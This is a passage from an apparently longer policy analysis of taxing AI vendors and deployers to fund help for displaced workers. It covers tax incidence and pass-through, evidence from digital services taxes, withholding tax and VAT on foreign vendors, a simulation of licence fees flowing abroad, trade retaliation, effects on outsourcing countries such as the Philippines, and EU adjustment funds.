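A tax on tokens or revenue treats useful and harmful uses alike. A hospital that gives its nurses an AI assistant and dismisses nobody pays the same rate as the insurer. Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* opposes taxing computing power for this reason, since AI sometimes replaces workers and sometimes helps them. Casar had suggested a higher rate for large corporations than for individuals, and his bill excludes some research and nonprofit uses, but neither rule distinguishes the hospital from the insurer. However, a tax meant to raise money doesn't have to single out harm, and at 3%, few hospitals would give up a useful assistant. If the aim is to discourage layoffs, a charge on deployers for each job they automate is more precise.

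Critics also expect AI work to move abroad. The Tax Foundation, an American research group, argues that even denying data centres faster tax deductions could send investment overseas, and The AI Daily Brief says a tax on American vendors would push their customers towards foreign ones. The risk is real for a tax on computing power but smaller for one based on the customer's location, because moving the laboratory or the computers doesn't change the bill. However, the state would then have to collect from foreign sellers. Casar replies that he doesn't want a "race to the bottom" with China, a statement of values that doesn't address how much business would leave.

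A stronger objection to a revenue tax is that the leading developers are losing money. Casar counts it as an advantage that his tax works before AI companies make a profit, and he is right that workers may lose their jobs before then. But a vendor without profits would most likely pass the tax on to its customers.

Earmarking an AI tax for retraining doesn't guarantee that retraining spending will rise by the amount the tax raises. Suppose a government spends $4 billion a year on retraining and receives $3.2 billion from a new AI tax that the law reserves for retraining. If it then cuts its ordinary retraining budget by $3 billion, it has obeyed the law, but total spending has risen by only $200 million. This could happen under Casar's bill because its training money would go to the existing federal workforce programme. A law can require the government to keep its ordinary retraining budget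 at or above its previous level. This is easy to check in the first year but harder later, when nobody knows what the budget would have been without the tax.

Some vendors support taxes on AI, and they may try to shape them. OpenAI has suggested higher taxes on capital gains and corporate income, or new taxes on automated labour. Investors would pay the capital gains tax, a company with losses would owe little corporate income tax, and the tax on automated labour might fall on deployers. Thomson Reuters' *Sanders Calls for Tax on Systemically Important AI Activity Payable in Equity* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have also proposed public wealth funds. Amodei's idea would cost his own company more, and Osmonbekov reports that he admitted it was against his economic interest. Even so, if a vendor volunteers to pay 3%, legislators may find it harder to ask for 10%. Vendors' support makes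 a law more likely to pass, but legislators should get their revenue estimates elsewhere.

Weinberg's 10% rate would raise less from AI than from the wages it replaces, because AI is cheaper. He chose the rate partly because it roughly matches what American employers pay in payroll taxes, so AI would no longer have a tax advantage over people. A 10% tax on the insurer's support wages would have raised €300,000, while the same tax on its AI contract would raise €100,000. The rate on the contract would have to be 30% to raise the same amount.

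### Saving in advance or waiting

Weinberg would start collecting now because nobody knows which industries will lose the most jobs, or when. The money would stay in a "lockbox" outside ordinary budgets, reserved by law for displaced workers. At the third-quarter rate of sales, three years of his 10% charge would bring in $32 billion, enough for about 1.9 million of the $17,250 packages. Three years of a 3% tax would pay for about 560,000.

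A government that waits for job losses before taxing vendors will collect too late to help the first people dismissed. Under Casar's bill, the tax would apply only to sales made at least a year after the law passed. If Congress acted only once a million people had lost their jobs, most of them would have used up their 26 weeks of unemployment benefits before any vendor paid. Schatz's second draft bill would start a broad government response automatically once unemployment had stayed above 5.5% for two quarters. Congress wouldn't have to act again, but the response would still come only after at least six months of high unemployment. A recession that AI didn't cause could also set off either trigger. Casar's bill lets the Treasury suspend or adjust the tax in a national emergency.

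Kelly's bill uses a third option, borrowing. The $30 billion would be available at the start, and the taxes would repay it. A 3% tax on the two vendors would take more than nine years to repay that amount, even if the debt carried no interest and all the revenue went to repayment.

The difference between saving and borrowing is smaller than it looks. American federal trust funds normally hold government bonds, so the Treasury spends the cash and has to raise it again when the fund needs it. The balances in English employers' levy accounts were similarly a promise of future money rather than cash set aside. A dedicated fund leaves the country better prepared only if the government borrows less in the meantime, or if the fund holds assets other than the government's own debt.

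Preparation also takes more than money. Sweden's study grant has had billions of kronor unspent while applicants waited for decisions. Under Weinberg's plan, a support worker dismissed next month would have no right to money from the reserve until Congress agreed on the rules. It would be safer to put a basic benefit into law first, as Kelly proposes, and keep the reserve for unpredictable needs.

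The reserve might also turn out to be too large. If vendors sell a great deal of AI that helps people do their jobs, the tax will keep raising money with few displaced workers to receive it. That happened to the West Coast dockworkers' fund, and much of its surplus went to registered members who still had jobs. Serena Booth, a computer scientist who supports Casar's bill, argues that the tax will raise little if predictions of mass job losses prove wrong, but that is true only if AI sales are also weak.

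## Who bears the cost when the vendor is foreign

Most plans to tax AI vendors come from the United States, where the leading vendors are based. In most other countries, such a tax would fall on imports. This is tempting because a government could collect money from shareholders abroad and spend it on displaced workers at home, but if vendors raise their prices in response, the country's own deployers pay instead.

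### How much of the tax a vendor can pass on

In a competitive market, the split depends on how strongly buyers and sellers respond to the price. Economists measure this with elasticities: the percentage change in the amount people buy or sell when the price changes by 1%. Ignoring minus signs, the buyers' share of a small tax is:

supply elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

If the supply elasticity is 3 and the demand elasticity is 1, buyers bear 75% of the tax. A small country that buys AI on the world market faces a very high supply elasticity, because vendors can sell the same computing capacity elsewhere. Its buyers would therefore bear almost all the tax, even if chips were scarce worldwide.

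Market power changes the result. Suppose buyers in a country demand Q units of an AI service when the price is P = 100 − Q. Each unit costs 20 to supply, all the sellers are foreign, and the government charges them 10 per unit.

If many sellers compete, the price equals the cost of supply, so it rises from 20 to 30 and sales fall from 80 units to 70. Buyers pay 700 more for the units they still buy and lose 50 of value on the ten they give up, which were worth an average of 5 more to them than the old price. The government collects 700, so the country is 50 worse off.

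A single vendor makes the most profit by setting its price halfway between its unit cost and 100, the price at which nobody would buy. The tax raises the vendor's unit cost from 20 to 30, so the vendor raises its price from 60 to 65, and its profit falls from 1,600 to 1,225.

| | Competing foreign sellers | One foreign vendor with market power |
|---|---|---|
| Price before and after the tax | 20 → 30 | 60 → 65 |
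| Units sold | 80 → 70 | 40 → 35 |
| Tax revenue | 700 | 350 |
| Loss to buyers | 750 | 187.5 |
| Loss to vendors | 0 | 375 |
| Net result for the country | −50 | +162.5 |

The first case assumes that sellers can supply any amount at the same cost and earn no rent. The second assumes that no rival can enter, that the vendor stays in the market, and that all its shareholders live abroad. If residents owned more than 43% of the vendor, their share of its lost profit would outweigh the country's gain. The result also depends on demand being a straight line, because with some other demand curves even a monopolist raises its price by more than the tax.

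A tax on revenue can be harder to pass on to customers than a charge per unit. EconoFact's *The US – EU Dispute Over Digital Services Taxes* (2025) gives the example of Facebook earning $3 billion from British advertisers. If showing another advert costs Facebook nothing, the price that maximises its revenue before a 2% tax also maximises its revenue after the tax. Facebook would therefore pay the $60 million without raising its prices.

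AI vendors differ because every answer uses computing power. Delivering its services cost OpenAI about 61% of revenue in early 2026. With the same demand line and that cost share, a vendor with market power would pass on about a third of a 10% revenue tax to customers.

Vendors that face strong competition would pass on more of a levy. The insurer's vendor, which roughly breaks even, would have to pass on a 3% levy in full. The government would then be taxing domestic companies, which it could do without involving the vendor.

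### How large platforms responded to digital services taxes

Digital services taxes show how foreign technology companies respond to being taxed. These taxes take a percentage of what large online companies earn from users in a country, whether or not the company has an office there. EconoFact counts 19 countries with such a tax and another 21 that have proposed one. Most cover advertising, marketplaces or streaming. Britain's covers only social media, search engines and online marketplaces, so it wouldn't apply to the insurer's AI contract.

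Amazon raised its fees for British sellers by 2% when Britain introduced its 2% digital services tax in 2020, according to Bunn's *Who Will Ultimately Pay the UK Digital Services Tax?* Google adds surcharges to advertisers' bills that range from 2% in Britain to 5% in Austria, according to *Taxing Cross-Border Services*, an International Monetary Fund working paper by Hebous, Crowley and colleagues (2026). In France and Italy, where the tax is 3%, the surcharges are 2% and 2.5%.

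Meta, which owns Facebook, took longer to pass digital taxes on to advertisers. Bloomberg Tax's *Meta Hikes Fees for Advertisers to Cover Europe's Digital Taxes* (2026) reports that the company told advertisers it had absorbed the taxes until then but would add "location fees" from 1 July 2026. An advertiser that buys $100 of adverts shown in Italy would pay $103 before VAT, according to the longer version of the article in Accounting Today.

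A surcharge doesn't prove that customers bear the full tax. An advertiser with $100 to spend may bid less for each advert once Meta adds 3%. EconoFact points out that a platform might also have political reasons for adding a visible charge, to turn voters against the tax, or for holding its prices for a while, to win goodwill. Meta's delay shows that a study of the first few years can miss a later increase.

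Better evidence comes from actual prices. *Navigating the Amazon* (Langenmayr and Muddasani, 2025) examines what Amazon charged independent sellers to store, pack and deliver their goods between 2017 and 2022. It compares France, Italy, Spain and Britain, which introduced taxes during that period, with Germany, which didn't. Amazon's fees rose by more than the tax in Britain, by about as much as the tax in France and Spain, and only slightly in Italy, where the increase could have been due to chance.

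The researchers then compared prices for identical products sold by independent sellers and by Amazon itself, whose own sales are exempt. The independent sellers' prices rose 0.8% to 2.6% more than Amazon's. In France, Spain and Britain, consumers paid between €1.10 and €2.70 more for every €1 of tax, or the equivalent in pounds. Rounding and increases in Amazon's other fees may explain why prices rose by more than the tax. In France and Spain, where the law fixes the price of new books, book prices didn't rise but the prices of other products did, which supports the view that sellers were passing on a cost.

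The 2025 version put the average increase in Amazon's fees at about half the tax. The 2026 version concludes that the increase roughly equaled the tax in most countries. Both versions find that Amazon bore only a small part of the burden.

Other evidence is less direct. A French forecast made before the tax began put 55% of the burden on consumers, 40% on businesses that use the platforms and 5% on the large internet companies. Hebous and colleagues find that countries import fewer digital services, relative to other services, after they introduce a tax. This is consistent with higher prices, but it doesn't show who bore the tax. Even a tax on profit may affect prices. *Global spillovers of taxation in the online advertising market* (2025) finds that Facebook's advertising prices rose in countries where its corporate tax rate went up.

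Cui and Hashimzade (2019) defend these taxes in *The Digital Services Tax as a Tax on Location-Specific Rent*, arguing that a platform earns some of its profit only because it has users in a particular country. It can't move those users, so it has a reason to stay and pay the tax. Michel, in *Foreign Digital Services Taxes Are Bad, but the Alternatives Are Worse*, accepts that owners bear part of the cost but thinks consumers bear most of it. The Amazon study supports Michel for online retail. An AI vendor probably earns even less of this location-specific profit, because the insurer can switch models more easily than a shop can find another marketplace with Amazon's customers.

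A government can't easily forbid companies to pass the tax on. The US state of Maryland taxed digital advertising and banned companies from adding the tax to customers' bills as a separate fee. A court struck down the ban in August 2025 because it restricted free speech, according to Brookings' *What is a digital ad tax?* Even if the ban had survived, companies could have raised their base prices.

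### Charging a company that has no office in the country

Since 1928, international tax rules have let a country tax a foreign company's business profit only if the company has a permanent establishment there, such as an office or branch. An AI vendor can serve the insurer without one. Wossnig (2026) notes in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* that British and European customers of a vendor such as OpenAI sign contracts with its Irish company or its American parent.

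Opening a local subsidiary might add little tax revenue. Suppose a subsidiary receives the insurer's €1 million and pays €950,000 of it to its parent as a licence fee for the model. It deducts the fee, reports a profit of €50,000 and pays €12,500 in tax at 25%. Tax inspectors can challenge the fee if it is higher than an unrelated company would have paid, but few unrelated companies buy anything comparable.

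Some countries, including India, Colombia and Nigeria, have changed their laws so that large digital sales can count as a taxable presence. Tax treaties often override these laws. Even where they don't, the usual methods assign profit to the places where a company has staff, assets or risks, so a country with only customers may have almost no profit to tax.

The table applies four alternatives to the insurer's €1 million contract. The rates are illustrative.

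| Charge | Who hands over the money | Amount | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital services tax of 3% | The vendor | €30,000 a year | Existing taxes mostly exclude AI services; risk of American retaliation |
| Withholding tax of 10% | The insurer, out of its payment to the vendor | €100,000 a year | Tax treaties often forbid or limit it |
| VAT of 20% | The insurer | €200,000 a year | Most other businesses can reclaim it |
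| €3,000 for each dismissed worker | The insurer | €300,000 once | It can't reach deployers in other countries |

With a 10% withholding tax, the insurer sends €900,000 to the vendor and €100,000 to the tax authority. The tax is simple to collect because the authority has jurisdiction over the insurer. But the contract may require the insurer to make up the difference so that the vendor still receives €1 million. The insurer would then pay €1.11 million in total, including €111,000 in tax.

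VAT is fairly easy to enforce even when the vendor is foreign. More than 60 countries require foreign companies that sell online services or low-value goods to consumers to register and pay. When the buyer is a business, it normally reports the tax instead of the vendor. Most businesses then reclaim it, so a phone company that buys AI bears no VAT in the end. An insurer in Europe usually can't reclaim it, because insurance is exempt from VAT there and an exempt business can't reclaim the tax on most of what it buys.

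The example has so far left out VAT, which would raise the cost of the AI service to €1.2 million and reduce the insurer's annual gain to €1.8 million. VAT therefore already costs some deployers far more than a 3% levy would. It doesn't reduce the vendor's profit, and displaced workers also pay it when they shop.

Hebous and colleagues favour VAT over digital services taxes because VAT doesn't build up as businesses sell to each other and it treats domestic and foreign sellers alike. They estimate that fully collecting VAT on all digital services would bring in at most the equivalent of 3.4% of tax revenue in emerging economies and 12% in advanced ones, much of it from domestic services. European countries already charge VAT on imported digital services, so they would have to raise the rate or remove exemptions to get new money for worker transitions.

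Charging the deployer, here the insurer, is the most direct option. The insurer can't claim to be outside the country, and it pays the same whether its vendor is American or Chinese. It would owe the charge even if it ran a free open-weight model. If the vendor would pass a tax on to the insurer anyway, charging the insurer has much the same result with fewer legal disputes. The case for taxing the vendor becomes stronger if the vendor gains enough market power to keep most of the surplus.

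### A simulation of AI profits leaving as a licence fee

Wossnig simulates a country in which a foreign owner does have that power. The model has 2,000 households, a business sector, a government and the rest of the world. Robots gradually take over routine work, and AI takes over most cognitive work. Competition eventually removes the profit from owning robots and servers, because anyone can buy more of them. But the AI's foreign owner keeps charging for the model itself, which nobody else can supply.

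This charge is set at a quarter of the value produced by cognitive work, or about 13% of the country's total output. It leaves the country every year as a licence fee. Companies deduct the fee from their taxable profit, so corporation tax raises almost nothing from it. The table shows long-run averages.

| Tax | Revenue as a share of output | Foreign ownership of the country's capital |
|---|---|---|
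| No tax on the fee | 0% | 69% |
| 15% on income from robots | 1.5% | 64% |
| 10% levy on AI revenue | 3.7% | 51% |
| 30% withholding on the fee, paid out to residents | 4.0% | 40% |
| Robot tax and AI levy together | 5.2% | 48% |

Foreign ownership rises because the AI's owner spends its income on shares in the country's companies. A tax leaves the owner with less to spend. In the basic version of the model, the owner can only buy shares because there is no trade in goods. If the owner takes all its income as goods, it ends up owning none of the country's capital, but output is about 30% lower because less money is invested there. Wossnig therefore treats 69% as the top of a range.

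Moving the servers abroad doesn't change long-run revenue from the AI levy or the withholding tax, because both depend on sales in the country. But when the owner can book part of its fee through a low-tax country, revenue from the combined taxes falls from 7.6% of output to 5.3%.

The owner may also offer less AI if the tax reduces its income. In the version of the model that includes this response, output falls to about 78% of its untaxed level, though revenue keeps rising with the tax rate up to the 40% tested. Wossnig limited how much damage the tax could do each year, so the model can't rule out a rate at which revenue would start to fall.

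Competition is an alternative to taxation in the simulation. If free models become good enough to replace the paid one, the licence fee disappears and foreign ownership falls towards zero. The country keeps more of the gain, but the government has no fee to tax. It could still tax local deployers and their customers.

The results depend on an assumed licence fee far larger than any country pays today. For Britain, a fee of 13% of output would be roughly £390 billion a year, more than four times the worldwide revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI at their third-quarter rate. Wossnig presents the fee as an assumption about a mature market. The results also assume that the owner doesn't raise its markup in response to the tax, although Amazon recovered most of its digital services taxes that way. And because the averages describe the economy after automation has run its course, they are little help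 in judging whether money would arrive in time for the first people to lose their jobs.

The simulation gives importing countries a reason to prepare a tax on AI revenue in case vendors become very profitable.

### Tariff threats and tax treaties

Even a country that would gain from taxing a foreign vendor has to consider how the vendor's government will respond. In the earlier example, the country collected 350 and gained 162.5 after subtracting its buyers' losses. Retaliation that cost its exporters more than 162.5 would leave the country worse off.

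The threat from the United States is serious. In August 2025, President Trump threatened to impose new tariffs on countries that kept their digital taxes and to limit their access to American chips. Limits on chips would hurt a country that wants to run its own AI. In December 2025, the United States threatened to retaliate against European companies. The Biden administration had also opposed the taxes, so a change of president might not end the dispute.

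Canada passed a digital services tax in 2024 and abandoned it in 2025, within three days of an American tariff threat, according to *Digital Services Taxes as Actually Implemented*. It has since become cautious about a related charge. KPMG reports that in June 2026 the Canadian government ordered a review of a requirement that large streaming platforms contribute 15% of their Canadian revenue to local programmes, because the platforms might raise their subscription prices.

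India has abolished both of its digital levies. The first, which ran from 2016 to April 2025, made Indian businesses withhold part of what they paid for foreign online advertising. The second, which ran from 2020 to August 2024, charged foreign online sellers directly.

Other countries have kept their digital services taxes. Britain's revenue from the tax grew from £358 million in 2020–21 to £808 million in 2024–25, enough for about 160,000 courses at £5,000 each. Five companies paid about 90% of the first year's total. Turkey cut its rate from 7.5% to 5% in January 2026, and Hungary has reduced its rate to zero, according to the Tax Foundation.

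Trade agreements may also limit a country's freedom to tax AI vendors. In some recent agreements with the United States, countries have promised not to impose digital services taxes that discriminate against American companies in law or in practice. A levy on only the largest AI vendors could break that promise, since most of them are American. A charge on all deployers would be easier to defend.

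In 2021, governments negotiating through the OECD agreed to let countries tax part of the profit that the largest multinationals earn from customers within their borders, in return for dropping digital services taxes. The plan covered fewer than 100 companies and less than 2% of global profits, and it has stalled. *Digital Services Taxes State of Play* (Bunn, 2025) describes a separate G7 agreement that could let American tax rules operate alongside the global minimum tax. The minimum tax wouldn't do much for an importing country, because it is meant to stop profits from being taxed at very low rates and doesn't give the country a share of those profits based on its customers.

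United Nations negotiators are preparing another approach, a protocol on taxing cross-border services, and plan to send a draft to the General Assembly in 2027. They still disagree about whether countries should tax the payments for these services or a share of the company's worldwide profit. Since 2021, the UN's model tax treaty has included a clause that lets the customer's country tax automated digital services, with a suggested rate of 3% to 4%. No treaty in force contains the clause. To add it, countries would have to renegotiate their treaties one by one, and the United States has little reason to agree.

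From 1998, members of the World Trade Organization repeatedly agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions such as software and films, but they failed to renew that agreement in March 2026. No country has introduced such duties so far, and 66 members have decided to keep the ban among themselves. Estimates put the possible revenue at no more than 0.33% of government income, and it isn't clear that an AI model's answer would count as a transmission.

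A country that acts alone is most vulnerable to retaliation, but widespread action also has a drawback. *The Economics of the Digital Services Tax* (2019) argues that a small country gains by taxing imported digital services because its tax hardly affects how much companies invest in them. If many countries do the same, companies earn less from improving their services, and quality falls everywhere.

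### When the lost jobs are in a third country

Each of the taxes described above requires a vendor, customer or deployer in the country imposing it. A country that exports services may have none of these, and the Philippines is a clear example. By the industry association's count, outsourcing there employed about 1.8 million people in 2024, a record, and earned about $38 billion. Much of the work is answering calls and messages for foreign companies.

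Suppose the European insurer uses a call centre in Manila instead of its own staff. It pays the call centre €2 million a year, and the call centre pays 100 workers €6,000 each. The insurer then cancels the contract and buys AI from an American vendor for €1 million a year, saving €1 million. The Philippines loses €2 million a year in exports, €600,000 of which was the workers' wages.

The Philippine government can't tax the insurer's saving or the vendor's sale. Its 12% VAT on foreign digital services, in force since 2025, covers only services used in the Philippines, and this one is used in Europe. The call centre is the only company involved that the government can tax, and it has just lost its customer. The country's social insurance pays dismissed workers half of their insured earnings for up to two months.

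By contrast, the insurer's own state gains overall. It has no new unemployed people to support and loses no wage tax. If it taxes profit at 25%, it collects another €250,000 a year for as long as the insurer keeps its saving. When the jobs were at home, the state lost more in wage tax than it gained in profit tax.

Irwin and colleagues argue that a token tax collected where people use AI would let poorer countries share in the revenue. The Philippines could then collect revenue from AI used within its borders, but not from AI used abroad to replace Philippine workers. The UN's proposals wouldn't help in the second case either, because they give taxing rights mainly to the customer's country.

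The Philippines could put a levy on outsourcing exports while the industry is still large. A 1% levy would raise $380 million a year, or $1.9 billion over five years. If 180,000 people then lost their jobs, the fund would have about $10,500 for each, more than a year's pay for the call centre workers in the example.

But under the pass-through formula, foreign clients would bear little of the levy because their demand is very elastic. They can move the work to India or switch to AI. Philippine call centres would absorb most of the levy through lower profits or pay, and some would lose contracts sooner. A small levy might still be worthwhile as insurance, but the workers would pay for much of it themselves.

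### Sharing the cost between countries

The EU has had a fund for this kind of shock since 2007. The European Globalisation Adjustment Fund for Displaced Workers originally helped people who lost their jobs because of changes in world trade. Since 2021 it has covered large restructurings whatever their cause, including automation. The EU pays 60% to 85% of the cost of training, job-search help and grants for starting a business, and national governments pay the rest.

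The fund would probably not cover the insurer's 100 support workers. A case normally needs at least 200 redundancies, either at one company and its suppliers within four months or in one industry and region within six. To reach that number, several insurers in the same region would have to cut jobs at about the same time. The fund also doesn't replace unemployment benefits, and allowances for participants can make up no more than 35% of the package.

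In 2024, the EU cut the annual limit of the European Globalisation Adjustment Fund from €186 million to €30 million, both in 2018 prices. If AI displaced 100,000 European workers in a year, the fund would have about €300 for each. Payment is also slow, because the Commission must assess each case before the European Parliament and national governments approve it. A government can start helping workers earlier and claim the money later, but only if it can cover the cost in the meantime.

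The money comes from the general EU budget, to which countries contribute mainly according to their national income. This spreads the cost between countries that gain from AI and those that lose, but the vendors pay nothing extra. A 3% EU-wide digital levy, stalled for years, could provide a separate source of income if it covered AI. A joint levy would also make each member less exposed to American tariffs, but vendors would probably pass much of it on to European customers.

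Loans can provide larger sums quickly. During the pandemic, the EU borrowed about €98 billion and lent it to 19 member states, mainly to pay workers whose hours had been cut. The countries have to repay the money, so the loans spread the cost over time more than between countries. Similar loans could help a state that has to pay for many transitions before it collects any new tax.

None of this money would go to the workers in Manila. The insurer's state could give them its extra €250,000 in tax revenue, which would come to €2,500 per worker, or five months' pay. But it would have little political reason to, because they don't vote there.

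The call centre could protect its workers better by asking the insurer for a long notice period when they sign the contract. Six months' notice would bring in another €1 million, including €300,000 for wages, without any new tax or treaty. But the insurer would want a lower price in return, and a rival in another country might offer to work without the notice period.
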